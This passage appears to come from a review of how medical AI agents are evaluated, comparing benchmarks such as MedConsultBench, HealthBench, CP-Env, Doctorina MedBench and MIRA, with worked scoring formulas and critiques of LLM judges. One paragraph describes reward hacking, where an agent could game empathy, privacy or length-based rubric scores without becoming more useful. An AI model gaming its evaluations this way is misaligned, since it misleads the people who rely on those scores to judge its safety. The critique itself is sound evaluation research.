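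Follow-up with actors was also simpler than it is in a clinic. Their cases had definite answers, and at later visits they mostly reported on the original complaint. The visits were a day or two apart even when the story covered months, and the physicians could reread the earlier chats. Liévin and colleagues think this probably helped the physicians, because they had to remember little.

### Why the results diverge

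AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, so a newer model doesn't explain its success. The much newer Gemini 3 Pro successfully revised fewer than half of its own plans on MedConsultBench.

Google built AMIE for managing patients over time, whereas MedConsultBench and ClinicalMC mostly test models without special additions. Extra tools and instructions can help a lot. In Asclepius, they raised the score for critical actions from 2.69 to 3.67. But when Liévin and colleagues put AMIE's conversational framework around Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, automated tests showed little or no improvement. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) later tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on AMIE's multi-visit benchmark with simulated patients. The model scored 80.1% for management reasoning before any extra training and 88.4% after practising on simulated consultations. A recent general model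 can do well on this kind of test, which suggests that the choice of test matters more than AMIE's special design.

AMIE also had access to the guidelines the scenarios were based on, while the models in MedConsultBench and ClinicalMC had to rely on the case and their own knowledge. This is a plausible part of the explanation, because the cancer study found that models do better when the request names the expected elements.

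The scoring methods differ even more. A specialist can approve any good plan, while ClinicalMC gives credit only for what the original doctors did, so an overlap of 4.7% doesn't mean that 95% of the treatment was wrong. MedConsultBench accepts any plan that meets the patient's constraint but measures completeness against a fixed list of expected treatments. Scoring the same plans both ways would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring, but none of these studies did that.

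The human baselines vary as well. Physicians in the AMIE study worked by text chat and used British guidelines that many of them may not have known well. Their overall plans were appropriate 72% to 81% of the time. ClinicalMC's medical student matched up to 92% of the recorded treatment. If the AMIE physicians had reached 95% on the specialists' ratings, AMIE would have appeared to tie with them.

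The studies also measure different skills. The models tested on MedConsultBench failed mainly at changing a plan after the patient objected, which the AMIE study doesn't score separately. An agent could write excellent plans at all three visits and still respond badly when the woman says she can't get to the clinic.

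## How stage scores are graded and combined

Every stage score depends on who or what does the grading. Software that looks up drug interactions gives the same result every time, but it catches only the interactions listed in its tables. Physicians can assess a plan that nobody anticipated, but their time is expensive, and in the AMIE study three specialists had to read each plan. An LLM judge can grade free text at almost no cost, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

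Some benchmarks split grading between an LLM and ordinary code. In *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026), an LLM reads the finished conversation and lists the agent's final diagnoses, tests and treatments. For each entry, it must cite a passage from the agent's final answer or state that there is no evidence. Code then compares the list with the answer key and calculates the scores. The LLM can still misread the conversation, but a physician can trace the error to a particular sentence.

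### HealthBench and its successor

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies using written lists of criteria called rubrics. The model being tested reads a conversation that ends with a user's question and writes the next reply. According to TechRound, GPT-4.1 marks the replies, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for misleading the user, and each conversation gets a score between 0 and 1.

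Suppose the 67-year-old woman with the cough writes that a doctor has prescribed clarithromycin and asks whether she can take it with her warfarin. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that clarithromycin strengthens the effect of warfarin | +10 |
| Tells her to call the prescriber or a pharmacist before the first dose | +7 |
| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | +3 |
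| Tells her to stop the warfarin on her own | −9 |

A reply that gives the warning and lists the signs of bleeding earns 13 of the 20 available points, or 0.65. If it also tells her to stop the warfarin, the score drops to 4/20, or 0.20. The judge only has to check narrow points, such as whether the reply mentions bleeding, because physicians made most of the medical judgments when they wrote the criteria.

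Liu and Liu (2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*) analysed HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and a quarter have 18 words or fewer. Their topics reflect what the public asks about, and allergic reactions and dehydration are among the most common. HealthBench grades a single reply, so it can't test whether an agent would take a full history or correct its own mistake at a later visit.

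A successor followed in April 2026. *HealthBench Professional* covers what clinicians use ChatGPT for in their work, namely advice on a patient's care, help with writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three of them settled each rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

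| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians' written answers | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Newer models have since overtaken these. The scores are low partly because OpenAI chose examples that its own best models found difficult, which probably also helps rival models a little. But the physicians wrote the conversations using ChatGPT for Clinicians, which ranked first, and GPT-5.4 is both the grader and a competitor. The 11-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over plain GPT-5.4 is therefore hard to interpret.

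### What judge reliability means

A judge is reliable in one sense if it gives the same answer the same mark twice, and in another if it gives the mark a clinician would give. Only agreement with clinicians suggests that the marks are right, because a judge that always gave the longer reply the higher mark would also be perfectly consistent.

The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement because some matches happen by chance. Researchers therefore often use kappa:

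> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a judge and a clinician each approve 90% of an agent's replies. If they approved replies at random at that rate, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90% of the replies, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

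The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, on the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1's marks agreed with physicians' marks about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This is the right comparison, although OpenAI made it for its own judge and benchmark.

The main text of MedConsultBench reports how consistently its AI judge marks the same work. Qiao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 mark the same outputs from 50 cases twice. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.87 for diagnostic reasoning, 0.82 for replies to the patient's follow-up questions and 0.92 for the safety of the plan. For the follow-up replies, the two marks differed by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over many cases removes much of this noise, but a single case's mark is unreliable, and these figures don't show whether the judge's marks are correct.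 The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 3.5 mark the outputs, but their results table covers only Claude Sonnet 3.7's agreement with itself.

For each measure that uses an LLM judge, two clinicians independently marked 200 examples, and a third settled serious disagreements. A table in the appendix gives kappa between the two clinicians and between the LLM judge and the clinicians' settled verdict.

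| What the judge marks | Two clinicians | LLM judge and settled verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the prescription | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Whether repeating a question was useful | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Suitable reply to a follow-up question | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Response to a patient's concern | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Advice that helps patients keep to the plan | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Shared decision-making | 0.77 | 0.69 |

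The judge does reasonably well but trails the clinicians on every measure, by 0.06 to 0.11. The real gap may be somewhat larger, because a settled verdict contains fewer slips than one clinician's marks and is therefore easier for the judge to match. Agreement is lowest on shared decision-making, both between clinicians and between the judge and clinicians. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges may favour longer or more polite replies, a bias that marking the same reply twice would not reveal.

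The answer key is also uncertain. Qiao and colleagues report in another appendix that the clinicians who built it agreed with a kappa of 0.84 on which facts are warning signs, 0.86 on which diagnoses are core, and 0.73 on sorting facts into essential, supporting and optional. Even a perfect judge would therefore be comparing agents with a key that other clinicians would have written somewhat differently.

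### CP-Env and Doctorina MedBench keep scores separate

*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) places agents in a simulated hospital. The agent first acts as a triage nurse and sends the patient to a department. It then acts as the specialist, taking a history, ordering tests, reading the results and either treating the patient or ordering more tests. After each encounter it writes a note for the next doctor. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, plays the patients, who are drawn from cases in medical journals.

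The researchers group 13 measures into three tiers and don't combine them. Clinical efficacy covers whether the agent completes the pathway, chooses the right department and names the right diagnosis. Process competency covers the agent's questions, the coherence of its reasoning, its notes, its choice of tests and its use of the results. Professional ethics covers privacy, empathy, the follow-up plan and how well the treatment fits the patient.

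An LLM judge marks most of these measures. The researchers publish its instructions, but no comparison of its marks with clinicians' marks. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| | Right diagnosis in top 3 | Needed facts asked about | Coherent reasoning | Overlap with the original tests | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8 | 85.3 | 20.7 | 3.1 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.7 | 64.2 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 49.2 |
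| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 62.9 | 46.6 | 5.3 | 64.2 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 17.4 | 51.2 | 64.7 | 24.3 | 50.2 |

GPT-5 was the best at diagnosis and at questioning patients, but its tests overlapped with the original doctors' tests by only 3.1%, measured as the tests both ordered as a share of all tests ordered by either. Zhu, Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to GPT-5 ordering too many tests, but that can't fully explain it. If the doctors ordered four tests and GPT-5 ordered all four, it would have to order another 124 to score 3.1%. GPT-5 must often have left out tests the doctors ordered or chosen different ones. Its low score for coherent reasoning is also doubtful, because the judge couldn't see GPT-5's hidden reasoning.

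An average of the 13 measures would hide this. It would also depend on measures that barely distinguish the models. For example, eight of the nine models scored above 92% for privacy, while scores for follow-up planning ranged from 17% to 51%.

Doctorina MedBench covers similar ground with four components, called D.O.T.S. for diagnosis, observations (meaning tests), treatment and step count. Kozlova and colleagues keep the combined score for checking their own software and report the components separately. They compared AI Doctor, their company's product, with GPT-5 on 254 invented cases:

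| | GPT-5 with a one-line instruction | AI Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| Expected alternative diagnoses listed | 23.6% | 46.7% |
| Treatment matches the key | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| No critical safety rule broken | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Exchanges with the patient, average | 0.66 | 11.85 |

GPT-5's only instruction was to imagine being a doctor and make a diagnosis. It wasn't asked for alternative diagnoses or a treatment, so its low scores on both are weak evidence of what it can do. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish that AI Doctor is better than a properly instructed GPT-5.

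The separate scores still show that GPT-5 asked almost nothing yet got 87% of the diagnoses right, so the patients' opening messages must contain enough information to make most of them. This makes the diagnosis score a weak test of history-taking. The safety score counts a rule as met if nothing in the conversation breaks it, so an agent that recommends very little will nearly always pass. The safe-plan rate that rewards refusals has the same flaw.

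The table leaves out seven of the 261 cases the researchers tried, because AI Doctor didn't finish six of them and GPT-5 didn't finish one. If unfinished cases counted as wrong diagnoses, AI Doctor's lead of 4.7 points would be between 2.3 and 5.0 points, depending on how each system did on the cases that only it finished. No independent physicians checked the scoring. The published comparison covers three of the four components, with no results for tests.

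### Turning twelve measures into one number

MedConsultBench does combine its stage scores. Qiao and colleagues describe the calculation in four steps:

1. They reverse the sign of measures where lower is better, such as drug interactions.
2. They rescale each measure against the tested models. The median model gets 0.5, and the other scores depend on how far each model is from the median, relative to the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the models).
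3. They multiply by weights. The five history-taking measures share 55% of the total, the two diagnosis measures 20%, the three treatment measures 15% and the two follow-up measures 10%.
4. They apply a safety gate. If a model makes even one serious prescribing error in the whole test, its total can't exceed 0.45.

The formula for step 2 is:

> Rescaled score = 0.5 + (model's score − median) / (4 × interquartile range)

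Gemini 3 Pro, for example, produced an acceptable new plan after 49% of patients' objections. The median across models was 36% and the interquartile range was 12 points, so Gemini 3 Pro's rescaled score is 0.5 + (49 − 36)/(4 × 12) = 0.77. Rescaled scores below 0 become 0, and those above 1 become 1. The 0.77 measures how Gemini 3 Pro compares with 18 other models, not its success rate. It would change if the researchers tested a different set of models, even if Gemini 3 Pro's answers stayed the same.

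The weights reflect the researchers' view that process matters most. Without the gate, an agent that scored zero on treatment and perfectly on everything else would get 0.85. Qiao and colleagues write that they used data on patient outcomes and medical errors to set the weights, but don't publish that analysis. The choice of weights makes little difference to their ranking, because all 12 measures put the 19 models in nearly the same order. It would matter more for agents with different strengths.

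The published totals don't follow the published method. Gemini 3 Pro's total is 0.808, above the cap of 0.45, although its plans include serious drug interactions and 6% of them fail the safety check. Every model's plans include some serious interactions, so the gate should have capped every total. With the cap applied, the 13 models (of 19) with totals above 0.45 would have tied for first place. The totals don't match the published rescaling either. GPT-5.1 on its medium setting is the median model on all 12 measures, so it should score 0.5, but its published total is 0.555. The individual measures are a much safer basis for comparing the models.

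The gate would be hard to use even if the researchers had applied it, because its effect depends on the size of the test. A model that makes one serious error per 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of triggering the gate in a test of 100 cases and a 63% chance in a test of 1,000. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests a gate for each case instead. In its draft rubric, clinicians give 0, 1 or 2 points in each of six areas, including use of evidence and attention to the patient's preferences. An unsafe recommendation or invented evidence fails the case whatever its total score. The share of failed cases then estimates how often the agent is dangerous, and a larger test makes the estimate more precise.

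### Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 0.76 to 0.52

The main finding of MedConsultBench is that models score much lower when a correct diagnosis alone isn't enough. Qiao and colleagues first score three models on diagnosis alone (the "static score"), then add conditions on the process, and finally apply the full set of conditions, which apparently includes a safe prescription and a successful revision. They also report what share of the "hidden errors" is of each type.

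| | Static | With process conditions | Full | Total fall | History, safety and revision errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 9.1% + 5.9% + 5.8% = 20.8% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 12.8% + 4.8% + 7.2% = 24.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 19.2% + 15.1% + 10.5% = 44.8% |

Some fall in the score was to be expected, because adding a condition can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The cases with a correct diagnosis and a good history are a subset of the cases with a correct diagnosis. Doctors' scores would fall too. Their plans fail the safety check about 5% of the time and their revisions about 19% of the time, but Qiao and colleagues don't report what doctors would score under the full conditions. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the fall reflects a weakness of AI.

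Despite its name, the static score comes from MedConsultBench's own cases, not from an exam. Models of Gemini 3 Pro's generation score above 90% on the exam questions in MedQA, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.52 doesn't measure the gap between passing an exam and treating patients.

The error shares don't add up to the total drops. For Qwen3-32B they total 44.8%, more than the 34-point drop, possibly because some cases contain several errors. For the two stronger models they total two to three points less than the drop, which double counting can't explain. In these two models, the safety and revision errors nearly equal the second drop (11.7 of 12 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 12.0 of 12 for GPT-5.1). Almost all the missing points are therefore in the first drop, so something in the process conditions besides the history errors the researchers list probably contributes to it.

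Despite these problems, the finding shows that agents that diagnose correctly often make a mistake elsewhere in the process. Gemini 3 Pro scores about a third lower under the full conditions than under the static ones, and Qwen3-32B scores more than 60% lower. The gap between the two widens from 0.21 to 0.31, so someone choosing between them on diagnosis alone would underestimate the difference. GPT-5.1 makes fewer safety errors than Gemini 3 Pro but more history-taking errors, and knowing this would help a developer decide what to fix.

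### One right answer or an acceptable range

Most of these scores compare an agent with a reference, such as the diagnosis in the record or the tests the original doctors ordered. Zhou and colleagues argue that a single reference works for tasks with a settled answer, such as recalling a fact or determining a cancer's stage, but works badly for choosing a treatment, because good doctors often disagree. In one study they cite, two reviews of the same cancer cases agreed at least partly in 79% of them. In another, 12 Japanese panels of cancer specialists assessed the same 50 simulated patients, and their recommendations matched an expert consensus only 62% of the time on average. An agent that also scored 62% would look poor on a benchmark, although it would match the average panel.

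One of the team's examples is a 63-year-old man with lung cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in his chest. Given the same complete information about him, some doctors would give drugs and then operate, while others would give chemotherapy and radiotherapy together. A benchmark that accepts only the operation gives no marks to an agent that argues carefully for radiotherapy, but full marks to one that chooses the operation for bad reasons. Scoring the steps instead of the answer has the same problem if only one sequence of steps counts. Some of the team work for Baichuan, whose medical models appear in such benchmarks, so the company has an interest in how they are marked. However, the evidence that cancer specialists disagree comes from independent studies.

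Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose replacing the single answer with a range of acceptable practice. Panels of clinicians from several specialties would set the range, drawing on guidelines, simulated encounters and records of real care, and would update it as the evidence changed. They would apply it to whether each action is appropriate at that point, whether the process is safe and whether the agent uses resources sensibly. For the woman with the cough, the ranges might look like this:

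| | Acceptable | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate actions | Any of several suitable antibiotics, after an X-ray or a convincing chest examination | An antibiotic for a cough that nobody has examined |
| Safe process | Checking her medicines and kidneys, in either order, before prescribing | Prescribing first and asking later |
| Sensible use of resources | An X-ray and routine blood tests | A full-body scan |

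Doctorina MedBench already does something similar for tests. Its physicians class each test as required, acceptable or unexpected. An agent loses marks for missing a required test or ordering an unexpected one, and acceptable tests don't affect the score. But Kozlova and colleagues report no results for this component, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue for ranges but don't test them, so it isn't clear how well ranges work in practice. The boundaries will be hard to draw. When the MedConsultBench clinicians did a similar task, sorting facts into essential, supporting and optional, their kappa was 0.73, the lowest in the construction of the answer key. If a panel resolves its disagreements by accepting everything, the range will be so wide that hardly any agent could fail.

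### Good marks for process, wrong answers

Process scores can't replace outcome scores, because an agent can reason coherently and still be wrong. In CP-Env, Seed-OSS 36B had the highest score for coherent reasoning and the lowest for diagnosis.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, studied the problem directly. They generated about 87,000 chains of medical reasoning, many with deliberate errors, and had a small LLM score each one. The score adds up good qualities, with coherence counting most, and subtracts penalties for invented claims and useless steps. The researchers then sorted the chains into groups with similar scores:

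| Group | Share of chains | Reasoning score | Match with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 82.0% | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| Coherent but wrong | 12.4% | 0.942 | 0.371 |
| Poor | 5.5% | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Because the errors were deliberate, 12.4% isn't an estimate of how often agents reason this way. The scores are more informative. Coherent but wrong chains score almost as high as good ones, even though the formula includes a small reward for matching the answer. This is partly because the final score is 1 / (1 + e^(−10S)), where S is the good qualities minus the penalties, and this curve flattens out near 1. Working backwards gives an S of about 0.69 for the good chains and about 0.28 for the coherent but wrong ones, a large difference that the formula shrinks to 0.06.

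When three specialists in geriatric medicine rated 300 of the chains, their ratings generally rose with the score, so the score does measure something doctors value. But in one experiment, giving a model scored examples of reasoning raised its coherence from 0.538 to 0.576 on open-ended questions, while its accuracy rose only from 22.9% to 24.6%, so measuring the reasoning alone would have overstated the improvement.

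Zhou and colleagues point out a limit of outcome scoring, which is that the "outcome" in most benchmarks is agreement with a reference answer, not whether the patient gets better. A prescription that ignores warfarin is a bad decision even if the woman happens not to bleed, and only a check on the process will reliably catch it. Process scores are most convincing for steps like checking for warfarin, where the omission itself is dangerous, and least convincing for matters of style or order, where good doctors differ.

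Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which an agent improves its score without becoming more useful. Process scores are especially vulnerable because many reward behaviour that is easy to imitate. CP-Env's instructions to the judge give "I understand that must be worrying for you" as an example of a reply that earns full marks for empathy, and an agent could add that sentence to every conversation. The privacy score rewards an agent for not asking irrelevant personal questions, so an agent that asked nothing personal would get full marks, even if it never learned about the unprotected sex that explains a young man's painful urination. Long replies can also meet more rubric criteria, so OpenAI's newer benchmark deducts points from very long ones.

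Pairing measures that conflict with each other makes this harder. For example, an agent can lower its testing costs by ordering no tests, but its diagnoses will be less accurate, and SDBench would reveal this because it reports accuracy and cost together. Zhou and colleagues also recommend changing a detail of the case and checking whether the agent's reasoning changes with it. If the woman no longer takes warfarin, an agent that understands the interaction should drop its warning about bleeding, but one that has only learned what earns the mark may keep giving it.

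## How agents compare with physicians on the same cases

A score of 60% on a medical benchmark could be good or bad, depending on how doctors score on the same cases. MIRA, the agent that Ferber and colleagues tested in a simulated hospital record, identified pneumonia in only 72.4% of the patients who had it, but physicians who worked through the same record also did worse on pneumonia than on most other conditions.

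Most studies of LLMs in diagnosis have not compared them with physicians, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues point out in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026). *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* shows why results are hard to interpret without that comparison. It tests seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of ChatGPT-5, on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best models gave patients the same urgency level as the hospital's physicians 61.7% of the time. But the physicians' decisions were the answer key, so the physicians have no score of their own. An agreement rate of 61.7% would be about as good as anyone could achieve if two physicians would agree on only 65% of these patients, but poor if they would agree on 95%.

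The result also depends on which physicians take part. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares three LLMs with two physicians on prenatal diagnosis. All three models beat the attending physician, who scored 80%, but they scored lower than the more senior chief physician on clinical reasoning. Physicians' working conditions also matter, as with SDBench's ban on references.

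### MIRA against two groups of physicians

MIRA starts with one line giving the patient's main complaint. At each turn it can question the simulated patient or use one of 11 tools, which return examination findings and test results, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit the patient. The tools offer more than 85,000 options, nearly all of them procedure codes. OpenAI's GPT-4o runs the conversation, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, plans the next steps. In a typical appendicitis case, MIRA takes a history, makes a plan, reads the examination findings, orders blood tests and then a scan, starts medication, requests the operation and admits the patient.

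Each of the 574 patients had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection and pancreatic cancer. MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of them correctly. To compare it with doctors, Ferber and colleagues chose 311 of these patients and recruited two groups of doctors in Germany. The first group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. The second had four residents, the least experienced of whom had only just passed the licensing exam, plus a radiologist and a cancer specialist. Both groups chatted with the same simulated patients as MIRA and used the same tools through a graphical interface.

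| | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all 311 cases | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of recorded blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of recorded scans requested | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA led the board-certified physicians by about 30 patients out of 311. Its lead was largest for pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) and very small for clots in the lung and inflamed gallbladders. The two were level on pancreatic cancer.

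MIRA also did better on treatment, which Ferber and colleagues scored only for patients whom both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly. MIRA requested 53.5% of the operations and other procedures that the patients had actually undergone, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. Its prescriptions followed guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. One of the clearest differences was in pancreatitis, for which MIRA ordered intravenous fluids more often. Board-certified physicians surely know that these patients need fluids, so part of the gap probably arose because they filled in orders less thoroughly for simulated patients than they would for real ones.

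A board-certified physician checked the medication safety of MIRA's plans for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for weak kidneys, no drugs the patient was allergic to and no unsafe opioid prescriptions. Three patients had duplicate prescriptions, which the physician considered clinically reasonable. Of 468 individual prescriptions, 97.6% had the right dose and 97% the right route, such as by mouth or into a vein. These are good results, but with only 56 patients, the true rate of severe interactions could still be as high as about 5%. The physician could also rate a plan "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted it, so missing information counted in MIRA's favour.

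All 574 patients had needed hospital admission, so an agent that admitted everyone would have made no admission mistakes. Ferber and colleagues therefore built 80 more cases of pneumonia and lung clots, in which about half the patients could safely go home. A modified version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed to be in hospital, but also 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 lung-clot patients who didn't. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but they would take up beds.

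### What the reviewers found

*Nature* published the anonymous reviewers' comments on MIRA and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File*. In the first version of the paper, MIRA matched 94.6% of the medicines patients were already taking at home, and the physicians matched 5.1%. A reviewer noticed that some physicians had written "continue home meds", which earned no credit because the scoring counted only drugs listed by name. When the team gave credit for the phrase, the board-certified physicians differed from the hospital's list in only 11.5% of decisions. MIRA still did better, recording 95.2% of the home medicines, but most of the original gap came from how the physicians had written their entries.

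The reviewers also objected to the original comparison group, the mixed group with four residents. The team then recruited the board-certified physicians, and MIRA's lead in diagnosis shrank from 17 points to 10. Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine, so none of the ten physicians were emergency specialists in the American sense. The p-value for the 10-point lead (below 0.001) is not conclusive, because it treats the 311 patients as the sample. Only four physicians saw those patients, about 78 each with no overlap, so one weak physician could have lowered a quarter of the results.

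A bigger problem is that the researchers kept only patients whose diagnosis on admission from the emergency department matched their main diagnosis at discharge. This makes the recorded diagnoses more trustworthy, because a discharge code alone can reflect billing or something that nobody could have known on the first day. A physician who reviewed the data for 90 cases agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. But the rule also removed patients whose doctors had first suspected the wrong disease, and one reviewer noted that diagnoses in real medicine are often ambiguous.

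The selection rule also means that the hospital's own doctors had the right diagnosis at admission in essentially every case. Board-certified physicians in the simulation missed 22%. Because of the selection, this gap doesn't show that the hospital doctors were better, but it does suggest that some of the missed cases would have been easier to diagnose at the bedside, with a patient to look at and colleagues to ask.

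One reviewer called the physicians' job "a task that was optimized for an AI agent not a human". Ordering blood tests may be an example. A hospital doctor usually orders a panel, such as a full blood count, with one click. Ferber and colleagues deliberately left panels out to make the task harder for MIRA, so each test had to be chosen individually from a long list. Ticking dozens of boxes is tedious for a person but trivial for an LLM. The reviewer who had raised the home-medicines problem also suggested asking the physicians how realistic the simulation felt. The team declined because the physicians' memories would no longer be reliable, and argued that the ten physicians' completion of the tasks was implicit evidence of realism. That argument is weak because people can also complete unrealistic tasks.

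The extra blood tests may also explain MIRA's higher accuracy. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, as did a reviewer who worried about cost and needless follow-up. Ferber and colleagues reply that MIRA still ordered only about half the blood tests in the original record and no more scans than the physicians. To compare test choices overall, they used a distance that penalises extra tests twice as heavily as missed ones:

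> Distance = 1 − shared / (shared + 2 × extra + missed)

The average record has 36 blood tests. On such a record, an agent that requests 18 of them plus 10 others scores 1 − 18/(18 + 10 + 18) = 0.61. A doctor who requests 10 of them and nothing else scores 1 − 10/(10 + 0 + 26) = 0.72, which is worse. The actual averages were 0.61 for MIRA and 0.78 for the board-certified physicians. The formula treats the hospital's 36 routine tests as the right number, so a doctor who orders only ten gets a worse score even if ten were enough. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, says more generally, in the same collection of reactions, that MIRA earns credit for reproducing what the hospital recorded, which isn't necessarily the best care.

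Two other objections are harder to resolve. One reviewer called the simulated patient a "perfect historian", and nobody knows whether a muddled account would hurt MIRA and the physicians equally. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the records, since researchers can register for access to MIMIC-IV. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely but concede that MIRA's results could be an upper bound.

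GPT-4o dates from 2024. A current model in the same software would probably do better, as Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, suggested in the Science Media Centre's collection.

### AMIE and the patient actors

Patient actors avoid the problem of a patient made from notes. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare an early version of AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. It used the same blinded text-chat design as the later three-visit comparison, but with a single visit.

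AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the right one more often than the physicians' lists did, whether counting only the first entry or as many as ten. The comparison favors AMIE on longer lists, because it wrote ten diagnoses while the physicians averaged only 5.36. It is fair at one and three entries, since every physician gave at least three. Specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. Specialists saw no significant difference in whether the agent made things up or whether it appropriately recommended escalating the patient's care, which are among the most important qualities for safety.

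To separate asking questions from interpreting the answers, Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the physicians who had asked the questions. AMIE's questions were therefore about as good as the physicians', and its lead came from how it interpreted the answers. When the researchers cut the conversations short, they found that the first ten turns of both sets of transcripts contained enough information for an accurate list of possible diagnoses. An automated marker scored this experiment, but its scores followed the same overall pattern as the specialists'.

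CRAFT-MD and MedConsultBench found large weaknesses in how models interview patients, but this result is evidence against concluding that models interview worse than doctors. Those benchmarks compare a model's interview with a complete case, or with short consultations on different terms. A doctor who has to interview the patient also ends up with less than the complete case. But AMIE isn't a fair stand-in for an ordinary chatbot, because Tu and colleagues trained it on transcripts of real consultations and thousands of simulated ones.

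The text chat probably exaggerated AMIE's advantage in bedside manner. AMIE's replies were much longer than the physicians', which can look like care and attention, and the physicians had only two practice sessions with an unfamiliar medium. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English.

### Treating a patient against the clock

In both of these studies, the patient's condition doesn't change while the agent or the physician thinks. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on patients who get worse with time. They connected it to Body Interact, a commercial simulator that medical students use for practice. The player sees a 3D patient, orders tests and treatments from menus, and normally has 20 minutes to stabilise the patient.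 The agent worked from screenshots. It also interpreted the chest X-ray and listened to the recorded lung sounds, skills that the text-based simulators can't test.

The agent played four cases 60 times each. The researchers compared its runs with 14,691 by student accounts and one per case by an experienced emergency physician.

| | Agent | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar at home: patient stabilised | 100% | 94.9% |
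| Pneumonia: patient stabilised | 88.3% | 77.8% |
| Pneumonia: correct diagnosis | 55% | 94% |
| Three emergency cases: patient stabilised | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Three emergency cases: correct diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Three emergency cases: average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Three emergency cases: recommended dialogue carried out | 22% | 62% |

The three emergency cases are pneumonia, stroke and heart failure. The students' average of 89.3% overstates their performance because about four in five of their runs were on the stroke case, where they nearly always succeeded. With the three cases weighted equally, students stabilised about 75% of patients, so the agent's lead is about 20 points.

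The low score for diagnosing pneumonia is partly due to the test's design. When the agent got it wrong, it usually chose sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection, from the four options. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised the pneumonia but argued that sepsis now described the patient better. That answer is defensible, but the test counts only one option as correct. The students' 94% may also be inflated, since 640 users produced the 2,175 pneumonia runs, and someone who has played a case before may remember the answer.

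The agent's speed is less meaningful than it seems because special software let it press any button directly, while people had to find the button in nested menus. The emergency physician, who had decades of experience, spent most of the heart failure case navigating the interface and ran out of time. One physician's performance is also a limited benchmark for expert care.

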